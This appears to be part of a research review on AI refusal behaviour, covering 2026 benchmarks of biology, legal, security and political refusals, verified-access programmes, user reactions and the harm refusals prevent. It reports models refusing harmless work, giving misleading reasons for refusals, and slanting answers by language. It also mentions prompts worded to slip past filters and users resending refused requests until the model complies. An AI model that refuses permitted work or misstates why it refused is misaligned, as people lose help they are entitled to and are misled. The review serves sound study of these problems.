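*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of biology. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts by hand, and the team sorted them by who should get an answer.

| Set | Prompts | Typical subject | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Evading the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA | No general users or ordinary researchers |
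| Biomedical dual-use | 149 | General methods for engineering viruses | Verified researchers |
| Related biology | 144 | Laboratory techniques, and well-known facts about risky topics | Everyone |

The team ran 52 models ten times on each prompt. Most models answered at least 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76%, followed by Opus 4.7 at 79%. Their mistaken refusals were mostly on borderline questions about subjects such as virology, biosafety and general facts about bioweapons. Anthropic's models also refused more conceptual questions than other developers' models, which mostly refused practical ones. A student who wants to understand a risky subject may therefore face the same refusals as someone who wants a protocol.

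The same models also refused the largest share of dangerous requests. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96% of the prompts in the two restricted sets, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 6%. J calculated from these results is between 0.81 and 0.84 for Opus 4.8 and between 0.75 and 0.78 for xAI's Grok 4.20. *RefusalBench* ranks Grok well ahead of Opus. Opus 4.8 does well when the harmless requests are mostly questions but badly when they are design work.

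A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again on 2 July. Its refusals in the restricted sets rose from 46% to 74%, with a filter now making almost all of them, but its answer rate on harmless questions changed by at most about 2 percentage points. This is good evidence that tightening doesn't have to affect harmless users much, though the test may be too easy to reveal side effects, because nearly all models answer nearly all of these harmless questions. Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5's refusals in the restricted sets fell from 67% to 52%, and Grok 4.20's from 80% to 68%.

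### Agents that do biology

When a scientist gives an AI agent a whole analysis, with data files and software to run, one refusal partway through can end the job. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent.

The 61 routine tasks come from published research. In one, the agent must design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The other 46 tasks are invented and contain a hidden hazard. In one of these, the agent gets a request for a plan to produce the protein described in an attached file, and it has to examine the file to discover that the protein is a toxin.

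The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than concealed hazards, so its J was below zero, which is worse than refusing at random. The team wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid words that would trigger a filter, while the routine ones are full of words such as "pathogen". The result shows that filters react to wording and are easy to get round when the hazard is hidden, but it doesn't show how they perform on dangerous requests written in plain language.

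Most refusals came from filters. For example, filters blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues suggest that agents could do better if they could reason about the biology first. When the team asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazards, up from 13%. But GPT-5.5 itself also rejected 20% of the routine tasks. On these figures, asking it to think about risk mostly made it more likely to reject tasks in general.

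### Where the biology tests agree

Models differed greatly in all of these tests, and Anthropic's Opus models were among the strictest in each. Models that refused more of the dangerous requests generally also refused more of the harmless ones, with Grok 4.20 as the main exception. Filters outside the model also caused many of the refusals.

The agreement is more convincing because the testers have different interests. Marshall's team works at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that wants stronger safeguards. *BioSecBench-Refusal* comes from two biotechnology companies. Patrick Boyle, who co-wrote it, is quoted in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describing his daily experience with leading models as "one of frustration".

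The tests disagree about how often models refuse harmless work. The table compares *RefusalBench*'s benign design tasks with BioTIER's harmless questions.

| Model | Benign design tasks refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | About 2% or less |
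| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 2% to 5% |

Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. GPT-5.5 will explain biology to almost anyone but refuses much of the work that a protein engineer does. Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain because it refused 95% of *RefusalBench*'s dual-use prompts but fewer than 30% of the more dangerous prompts in BioTIER's restricted sets. A filter in the service one team used to access the model could account for this, so the 94.6% at the top of *RefusalBench*'s range may not reflect the model's own behavior.

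None of these tests includes Anthropic's newer Fable models, or reflects the large cut in Fable 5's biology blocks in August.

### Lawyers who state their role

Guides to using AI often advise people to tell the assistant who they are. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, published in October 2026, tested this advice in criminal law. The researchers chose four small models that run on an office computer, because courts and law firms often can't send confidential files to a commercial service. From OR-Bench, the set of risky-sounding prompts described earlier, they took 1,000 harmless prompts about subjects such as violence and illegal acts. They sent each prompt alone and then after an opening such as "I'm a defense lawyer".

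Claiming a legal role multiplied refusals by 2 to 20 for three of the four models. Claiming to work for a national supreme court generally had a larger effect than claiming to be a defence lawyer. Google's Gemma 4 and the Swiss model Apertus refused more often with the legal roles than with an opening from a known jailbreak that told the model to ignore its restrictions. The fourth model, Qwen3, refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without a role, and adding one made no significant difference.

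The researchers then split 200 real criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court into 1,652 paragraphs and asked the models to extract the key information. Gemma and Qwen refused almost none of these requests. The other two refused more when the prompt mentioned a supreme court, and the size of the increase depended heavily on the language.

| Model and language | Refused without a role | Refused with the supreme court role |
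|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, English | 19% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1, French | 13% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1, German | 26% | 29% |
| Apertus, English | 1% | 4% |
| Apertus, French | 1% | 19% |
| Apertus, German | 1% | 3% |

A French-speaking clerk who used Apertus would therefore get many more refusals than a German-speaking colleague doing the same job. The researchers checked Apertus's German replies to the OR-Bench prompts by hand and confirmed that they were real answers. But there is no consistent order among the languages. Llama refused German paragraphs most often when no role was stated, and English ones most often with the supreme court role. The results suggest that safety training carries over unevenly between languages.

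### Security defenders who say they have permission

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in computer security. They collected 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The organisers had authorised all the work, so any refusal on security grounds was a mistake.

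Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most urgent work. The models refused 44% of requests to make systems harder to attack, 34% of those to analyse malicious software and 19% of those about responding to an attack. They refused none of the requests to analyse activity logs.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their authorisation, for example by saying that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Mentioning authorisation may not have caused the extra refusals, because students may have done so mainly when a request sounded suspicious. The figures imply that only about 140 of the 2,390 prompts mentioned authorisation.

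Campbell and colleagues tried to isolate the effect by rewording refused prompts to remove the statement. The refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they reworded only the refused prompts, the rate could not have risen, and the models might have answered some of those prompts on a second attempt without the rewording. A stronger test would also reword the prompts that the models had answered.

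The models also refused prompts with terms such as "exploit" or "payload" more often than others, at 30.5% compared with 11.2%. But such words and claims of authorisation did not predict well which individual prompts the models would refuse. Embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, predicted refusals much better. The models therefore seem to react to how closely a request resembles an attack overall, so a defender can't always avoid a refusal by leaving out a few words.

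All three models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. *RefusalBench* provides some newer evidence of the same effect. When the system prompt described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 62% of a group of benign prompts, up from 42%. That result comes from only 12 prompts, each tried five times, and the margins of error overlap. Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro still refused nothing, so the effect is far from universal.

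A model can't check a user's claim to be a lawyer or security defender, so it could reasonably ignore the claim and treat the user like everyone else. Being unable to check doesn't justify treating honest users who state their role worse than those who don't, because people with bad intentions can easily learn to say nothing too. An AI agent is less able to adapt, because its instructions will often state that it has permission to do security work, and there may be no one to reword a request after a refusal.

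### Criticism of governments

Political refusals depend on whom the user wants to criticise. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). It asked them for flyers and poems criticising the governments and leaders of ten places. Suzor's *An Export We Don’t Want* lists five where the law restricts such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five where the law permits it (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

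On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive governments and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against the king of Thailand or the leader of China.

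The models' stated reasons were often misleading. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which doesn't bind someone in Australia. Other replies cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, yet the same model criticised Trump or Charles without mentioning it. A user who believes the explanation may conclude that nobody can get this kind of help.

A more charitable explanation for some of these refusals is the risk to the people involved. Handing out a protest flyer is much more dangerous in Riyadh than in London, and one Claude reply did mention the risk to individuals. That risk could justify a warning, but it is a weak reason to refuse a poem or to refuse a protester in Brisbane.

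The Oversight Board could not determine the cause of the gap in refusals. Possible causes include biases in the training text, side effects of safety training and deliberate restrictions. The Board used few prompts, and with five places in each group, one or two governments could account for much of the gap. The models refused at similar rates for both groups when the researchers asked for opinions about governments instead of flyers or poems. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, often because of the legal risk or danger.

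Counting refusals also misses differences in the answers. In research that Fortune (2026) covered, reviewers rated Chinese-language answers as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than English ones 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. This slant is harder to notice than a refusal, because nothing tells users that the answer might differ in another language.

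The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected a reply, and to name the restriction. The user would then know to try elsewhere, even if the models still didn't write the flyer.

### Verified access for professionals

Developers can check a user's identity separately and then relax the filters for that account, so that they don't have to rely on claims typed into a chat. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* recommends this for BioTIER's dual-use set. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes.

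Anyone can use Claude to review code for flaws, fix known problems and look for weaknesses in their own software. But Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt other security work, such as analysing malicious software or confirming that a weakness can be exploited. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users less restrictive classifiers.

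The programme began with one level of access and now has three, covering recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic, organisations that use its developer interface or have an Enterprise plan can apply for any level, while customers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans can apply for one, called Defense Access. Security professionals with the same skills who do the same work may therefore be eligible for different levels of access, depending on their type of account.

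Approval can be quick. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked and then given access about three hours later. It suggests that the first people approved had public work connected to an organisation, such as published findings, conference talks or a security firm with customers. This is one practitioner's impression, but if it is right, beginners would have more difficulty getting approved than established researchers.

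Privacy can be another obstacle. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form from April 2026, excluded organisations whose agreements barred Anthropic from keeping any of their data, and in July Anthropic still required applicants to allow data retention. Misuse is hard to detect without records, but the requirement excludes defenders whose clients insist on confidentiality. The same need for confidentiality leads courts to use small models of their own.

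OpenAI's programme for biologists, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, has more requirements. It is open only to organisations, which must prove their identity and show that the research fits their mission. The application also covers the risk from their own staff, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Organisations must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and most must agree to cover certain legal costs if someone breaks the terms. In return, they can use OpenAI's main models for work such as developing vaccines, analysing genomes and teaching under supervision.

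A separate model, GPT-Rosalind, is for more advanced life-science research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced in September that eligible organisations worldwide could apply. They need an Enterprise or Business agreement, and a subscription alone isn't enough, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. University laboratories in the United States have their own plan. Some defensive projects, such as disease surveillance and pandemic preparedness, can get free access through OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*.

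OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Access programmes like this one reduce the friction mainly for people at established institutions. An independent biologist can't apply to OpenAI's programme without an organisation, however legitimate her work is. A small start-up may qualify in principle but have nobody to put in charge of insider threats. A university laboratory outside the United States can't use the academic plan and would need a commercial agreement to get GPT-Rosalind.

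Verifying users makes sense for dual-use work, where the developer needs to know who is asking. It is a poor remedy for the refusals of benign requests in *RefusalBench*, because people shouldn't have to prove who they are to ask about an ordinary human protein. It also can't help a lawyer who runs a model on her own computer, since no company is there to verify her, or a protester who wants a flyer about the king of Thailand, since no professional credential applies.

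## How do users respond when refusals are tightened?

Users generally dislike refusals, especially ones that cite ethics. After a refusal, some give up on the conversation and others resend the same request, sometimes until the assistant complies. Users react less negatively when the assistant offers partial help. Explaining the refusal also helps, at least when refusals are rare. It is much less clear whether stricter refusals drive people to other assistants, because few researchers can track users across products.

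### Reasons and partial help

*Let Them Down Easy!* reports an experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each made eight requests, four with an assigned harmless motive and four with a harmful one. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone who wants jokes that could be used against a group of people. Participants then rated a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance, using seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the assistant again.

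Each reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, a partial answer or a full answer. The partial answers gave general information, with no details that anyone could act on and no notice that anything had been withheld.

Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was harmful. They liked flat refusals least. Partial answers lowered every positive rating by less than half as much as flat refusals did, and the other two kinds of refusal fell in between. Giving a reason mainly made the model seem more open about its decision. Whether the reply matched what the participant expected mattered most, and the assigned motive had almost no effect by itself.

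These participants were playing a role and didn't need the information, so a vague reply did them no harm. Someone with a real task might be more annoyed to read three paragraphs before finding that the answer is useless. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed people who use chatbots for mental health support. One experienced user preferred hard refusals because she could tell when they happened. She said soft refusals seemed gentler to newcomers but were "camouflaged". The role-playing experiment didn't test a partial answer that states what it leaves out, which might keep most of the benefit without misleading anyone.

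A 2024 experiment by Wester and colleagues had about 105 participants. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found brief refusals without a reason more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than informative ones.

Nahar and colleagues tested whether explaining refusals still helps when refusals become frequent, as they do under stricter rules. They showed 599 people answers to 18 factual questions. Each group saw zero, two or four refusals, and the remaining answers were a mix of true and false. Some groups were told only that the system could not answer. Others were also given a short reason, either that it had found too little information or that the information conflicted. The table shows average satisfaction with the refusals, from 1 to 5.

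| Refusals among 18 answers | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Participants may have tired of reading the same two reasons, in which case more specific ones would work better. Even when given reasons, the group that saw two refusals was slightly less satisfied across all 18 answers than the group that saw no refusals (3.21 compared with 3.38).

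Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. On average, answers scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals, while true answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than false ones. This is a good reason not to base an assistant's refusal rate on satisfaction scores. Refusals also didn't make participants consider the system's other answers more accurate.

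All the refusals in this experiment were about missing knowledge. A refusal on ethical grounds can imply that the user has done something wrong, so people may react differently to it and to the reason given.

### Votes between two answers

On the website Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest and was right 88% of the time in a test. The categories included ethical refusals, which cite concerns such as safety or law, technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to live prices, and replies that gave a warning but still attempted the task.

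| Type of reply | Won, all comparisons | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical warning | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Pasch found that ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones. The gap remained after adjusting for the models involved, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the prompt.

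Users were a little more forgiving if the request looked harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt and 7% when it didn't. They won 15% of the time when the prompt was about illegal activity. But the tool didn't flag 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals, and many of these were about things like edgy jokes or cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful requests, so not all of these refusals were mistakes.

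Longer ethical refusals won more votes, and an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a 9-point increase in their share. Pasch takes this as a reason to include context and alternatives. However, the same increase in length went with a gain of about 8 points across replies in general, so voters may just like long answers. Closer similarity to the user's prompt went with a gain of only 1.6 points.

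Arena votes are a harsh test because the user sees the refusal next to another model's answer. In an ordinary app, the user doesn't know whether another assistant would have helped. The Arena also attracts people who enjoy testing models. The votes are strong evidence of what these users prefer, but they don't show what people do after a refusal.

### Giving up and trying again

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked at what users did next in two public collections of chatbot conversations. He measured whether a user who was refused on the first message sent another one. The effect he wanted to estimate is:

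effect = share of refused users who continued − share of the same users who would have continued if answered

Nobody can observe the second share directly, so Kireyev estimated it by using the fact that models choose their words partly at random. The same prompt therefore sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer. For example, two people sent the model Vicuna an identical request for a speech in the style of a gangster. It refused one, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation. When prompts weren't identical, he adjusted for their meaning and their risk scores.

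Before adjustment, users whom the model Koala refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than other users. After adjustment, the gap was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, so a simple comparison overstates the effect of refusals.

The study covers 15 models and gives 13 reasonably precise estimates of how a refusal affects whether users continue. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six show no clear effect. The table gives some of the results.

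| Model and sample of users | Effect on continuing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | −13.4 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | −9.8 |
| GPT-4o, general sample | −7.6 |
| GPT-4o, sample with extra risky prompts | −2.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, general sample | −1.0 (no clear effect) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, sample with extra risky prompts | +8.2 (no clear effect) |

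The two GPT-4o results come from the same version of the model, so they probably differ because different people were using it. It is therefore also risky to read the GPT-4 results as progress, because the users and their requests may have changed between versions.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the exception, which Kireyev traced to persistent users. After a refusal, 41% of the next messages were empty. An empty message makes the model try again, and it often then produced what it had just refused. Of the messages with text, 78% repeated or escalated the request. About 17% used tactics typical of jailbreaks, compared with 5% after the model had answered. Someone who continues after a refusal may therefore be frustrated, determined or trying to misuse the model, and a company that takes continued conversations as a sign of satisfaction would be wrong in all three cases.

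The study could also make the opposite mistake and count users as giving up when they had rephrased the request in a new conversation. Every prompt in the analysis had at least a slight risk score, so the 17-point loss presumably includes some people the refusal was meant to stop.

The results also call for caution because the models are old and the two collections come from research sites whose users tend to be enthusiasts. The adjustment works only if it accounts for everything that affects both the refusal and the user's decision to leave. In six of the 13 estimates, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result. A weaker factor could overturn the other seven.

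Wording seems to matter here too. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, short refusals reduced continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. This agrees with the Arena votes, and a taste for long answers is less likely to explain it because these users weren't comparing two replies. But the result comes from a single model, which may give short and long refusals to different kinds of request.

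### Moving to another assistant

Most of the direct evidence of switching comes from individual accounts. Tang and colleagues interviewed a person who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance and turned to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused to discuss religious rituals. The University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads* quotes another user who stopped using a tool because they were worried about setting off arbitrary warnings.

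That quotation comes from *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025). They found that Reddit users were often frustrated both by mistaken blocks and by the lack of help afterwards. They also read the policies of 14 AI products, and only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts. Most of those processes covered restricted accounts rather than refused requests. DreamStudio, an image generator, advised users who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try another prompt. Users who can't appeal can mainly rephrase their request or leave.

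Kireyev also cites a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot, in which about 45% of the customers who abandoned it for good did so after one unsuccessful exchange. One failure can therefore be enough to drive a customer away, but the 45% figure isn't the share of customers who left after a failure, which could be small. A bank's customers can also phone the bank.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to estimate how refusals affect the market. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open models, but they also refused more. In the estimates, this strictness lets weaker open models compete for users with risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, proprietary models could gain even more of the market.

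The estimate is plausible for people who already try several models. But choosing another model on a comparison site takes one click, while a paying subscriber who leaves would lose saved conversations and perhaps months of memory, so an occasional refusal probably isn't enough to make her switch. If stricter refusals push people with risky requests towards open models, that also reduces the benefit of refusing those requests.

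### Reactions that change with time

Most of these studies measure reactions within seconds or minutes, so they could miss a later change of mind. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Both groups read written examples of refusals and rated the effects they expected on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07, about neutral, for the long term. Professionals gave slightly higher ratings than users. The researchers took the examples from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented.

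In interviews with six users and ten professionals, one man said he was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject with him, and that it felt like losing a friend. He later decided that it had been right to tell him to seek help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, but others couldn't use the help on offer or hadn't needed it. Another man remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and felt infantilised when he was told to see a doctor.

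Restrictions aimed at people in crisis also affect many users who aren't in crisis, and OpenAI has acknowledged this. In September 2025, the company said that ChatGPT would start passing some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models. Users complained that ChatGPT switched models mid-conversation without asking them. In October, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users who had none. He said that OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases.

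Altman's statement is better evidence than the complaints, because a company has little reason to exaggerate the downsides of its own safety measures. But he gave no figure for how many people were affected or how many left. He was also announcing looser rules, which gave him a reason to stress the problem with the old ones.

### Complaints about Claude and Gemini

Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (July 2026) describes one regular user's experience. The reviewer was planning a short story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious traditions. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to help, even after the reviewer explained that it was fiction, but helped without comment when given the same prompts in a new conversation. Claude also objected to a question about Zoroaster's influence on Judaism. When asked about the biology of an invented alien species, Fable 5 handed over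 to Opus 4.8, which answered only a reduced version of the questions.

The reviewer suspected that Anthropic had made all its models more cautious after the US government raised security concerns about Fable 5. Anthropic had disclosed only the safety margin on Fable 5's classifiers, which may explain the alien biology case, and Sonnet 5's extra refusals of harmless cybersecurity requests. Neither explains a written refusal to help with a story about religion.

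The successful second attempt suggests chance played a part. When Jordan resent refused prompts in August, most models gave mixed results on only about a tenth of them, but a long conversation leaves more room for chance because each reply affects the next. The reviewer also tried again over a weekend and met real resistance in only one of about six chats. That could mean Anthropic had changed something or the earlier refusals were bad luck.

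The reviewer had the least trouble with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. But Opus 4.7's score fell sharply on *RefusalBench*'s protein design tasks, so a novelist and a biologist could reasonably disagree about whether it is too strict.

The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) traces a wave of complaints to an update of the Gemini app around 26 August. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models", not filters. Users on Google's support forum reported that the app blocked ordinary fiction and role-play, and one said it treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. Others said whole conversations disappeared after one message triggered a filter.

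The timing is weak evidence for the article's claim that the app update caused the problems. Developers reported similar problems in AI Studio, a Google website that doesn't depend on the phone app. A change on Google's servers would explain both, and it could have happened on a different day from the update.

A user who reported 26 test cases claimed that the filters blocked harmless writing but let explicit images through. The AI Downside dates this report to 9 August in one place and 9 September in another. If the first date is right, the tests came before the update and can't show what it changed. The second date is a day after the article was published.

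The article also cites figures from MWM, an app-tracking site, that put Gemini's rating in Google's app store at 4.66 stars before the change and 3.86 after. If these were averages of all ratings ever left, new ratings would have to make up more than a fifth of the total to cause that drop, even if they were all one star. That is very unlikely within two weeks for such a widely used app. The lower figure more likely describes recent reviews, which would mean that recent reviewers were unhappy but would be weak evidence about other users.

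### What complaints can and can't measure

The number of complaints depends on three things:

complaints = users × share affected × share of affected users who complain

The number of complaints about mistaken refusals doesn't show how common they are, because it also depends on what share of the affected users complain. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users. If 0.1% of them are mistakenly refused and 1% of those complain, there will be 100 complaints. There will also be 100 if 1% are mistakenly refused and 0.1% of those complain, although the problem is ten times as common. The share who complain can also jump when a news story or a popular thread gives people somewhere to complain, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

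Researchers who study complaints face the same limit. Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit communities for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse", and kept 1,123 relevant posts out of 5,185. This is a sensible way to learn what kinds of problems people have, but the proportion of relevant posts reflects how well the search terms worked, not how often the products refuse.

A poll in Android Authority's article asked whether Claude had been pushing back harder and drew 631 votes. The voters had opened an article whose headline says that the latest models are ruining Claude, and people who agreed had more reason to open it and vote. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about four percentage points, therefore doesn't apply, and collecting more votes in the same way wouldn't remove the bias. App ratings have the same problem, and they also combine refusals with crashes,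 prices and everything else users like or dislike.

Complaints are still useful for finding failures that nobody thought to test for, such as the blocked Markdown question. A company can also treat a sudden burst of them as a signal to start investigating. To find out whether refusals increased, testers need to send the same harmless prompts before and after a change, as Marshall's team did with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers about biology.

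Measuring how users react requires conversation logs, which companies have but outsiders usually don't. Kireyev's method is inexpensive, at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, but it works only if the model refuses some requests and answers similar ones. Llama 2 13B refused 68% of risky prompts, and its refusals were too predictable for him to get a precise estimate. If a company tightens refusals until they are nearly automatic, it will need another way to measure users' reactions, such as introducing the change to a randomly chosen group first.

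## What harm do stricter refusals prevent?

Stricter refusals reduce the number of harmful answers an assistant gives. Whether they also leave would-be wrongdoers with less help depends on the task, and there is very little direct evidence that less harm happens in the world as a result. A rough formula shows how the three claims are connected:

harm prevented = A × r × u × H

A is the number of harmful attempts that involve the assistant, and r is the extra share of them that it refuses under the stricter rules. A refusal lowers an attempt's chance of success by u, and a successful attempt does harm H. The first claim is about r, the second is about u, and the third is about the whole product. If people can get the same help from a library, u is zero, so refusing every harmful attempt would prevent no harm.

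### Fewer harmful answers

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model meant to improve its replies to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach. The report gives results for three kinds of conversation. A poor reply here means one that falls short of the behaviour OpenAI wants.

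| Signs in the conversation | Users per week | Fall in poor replies, real traffic | Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Good replies on a hard automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

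These conversations are rare, but 0.15% of weekly users is 1,500 people in every million. OpenAI says the percentages are its best current estimates and could change significantly as its methods improve.

The automated test probably overstates the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new mental health and reliance tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly. On the psychosis test, the share of poor replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. The clinicians compared the update with a different older model, so the two figures don't strictly conflict. Their figure is safer to rely on, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

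The real-traffic figures avoid that problem, but they are relative. A 65% fall could mean that poor replies went from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

Only part of this improvement comes from refusing more. OpenAI also taught the model to calm people down, question delusional beliefs and encourage contact with friends and family. It expanded access to crisis hotlines and moved some conversations to safer models. OpenAI estimates that its latest models at the time stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. This is the result closest to a test of refusals, because users asked for self-harm instructions in some of those conversations.

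These figures leave out people who weren't in distress but got a cautious reply anyway. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of such rare conversations. About 5 messages in 10,000 contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would flag about 10 harmless messages for every 4 or 5 it correctly caught.

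Anthropic's results against jailbreaks, the rise in Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biology requests, and these figures are together strong evidence that developers can reduce harmful answers when they try.

### Less help for would-be wrongdoers

A refusal can only take away help the model would otherwise have given, so researchers can estimate the most harm refusals could prevent by comparing people who have a model with people who don't.

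The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found little difference between novices with access to leading AI models and those with only the internet. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. Half of them, chosen at random, had the models as well as the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers.

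Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true completion rate with models could plausibly be as low as 2% or as high as 17%. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the lower rates it observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

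There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with models were more likely to succeed at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), and did so about six days sooner. They also got further through most of the procedures. In an analysis it hadn't planned, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The benefit was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems such as troubleshooting virology experiments and writing code for biological analysis. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of "4.16×" is an odds ratio, so accuracy rose by a somewhat smaller factor. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts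 had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Assignment was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between working with and without models.

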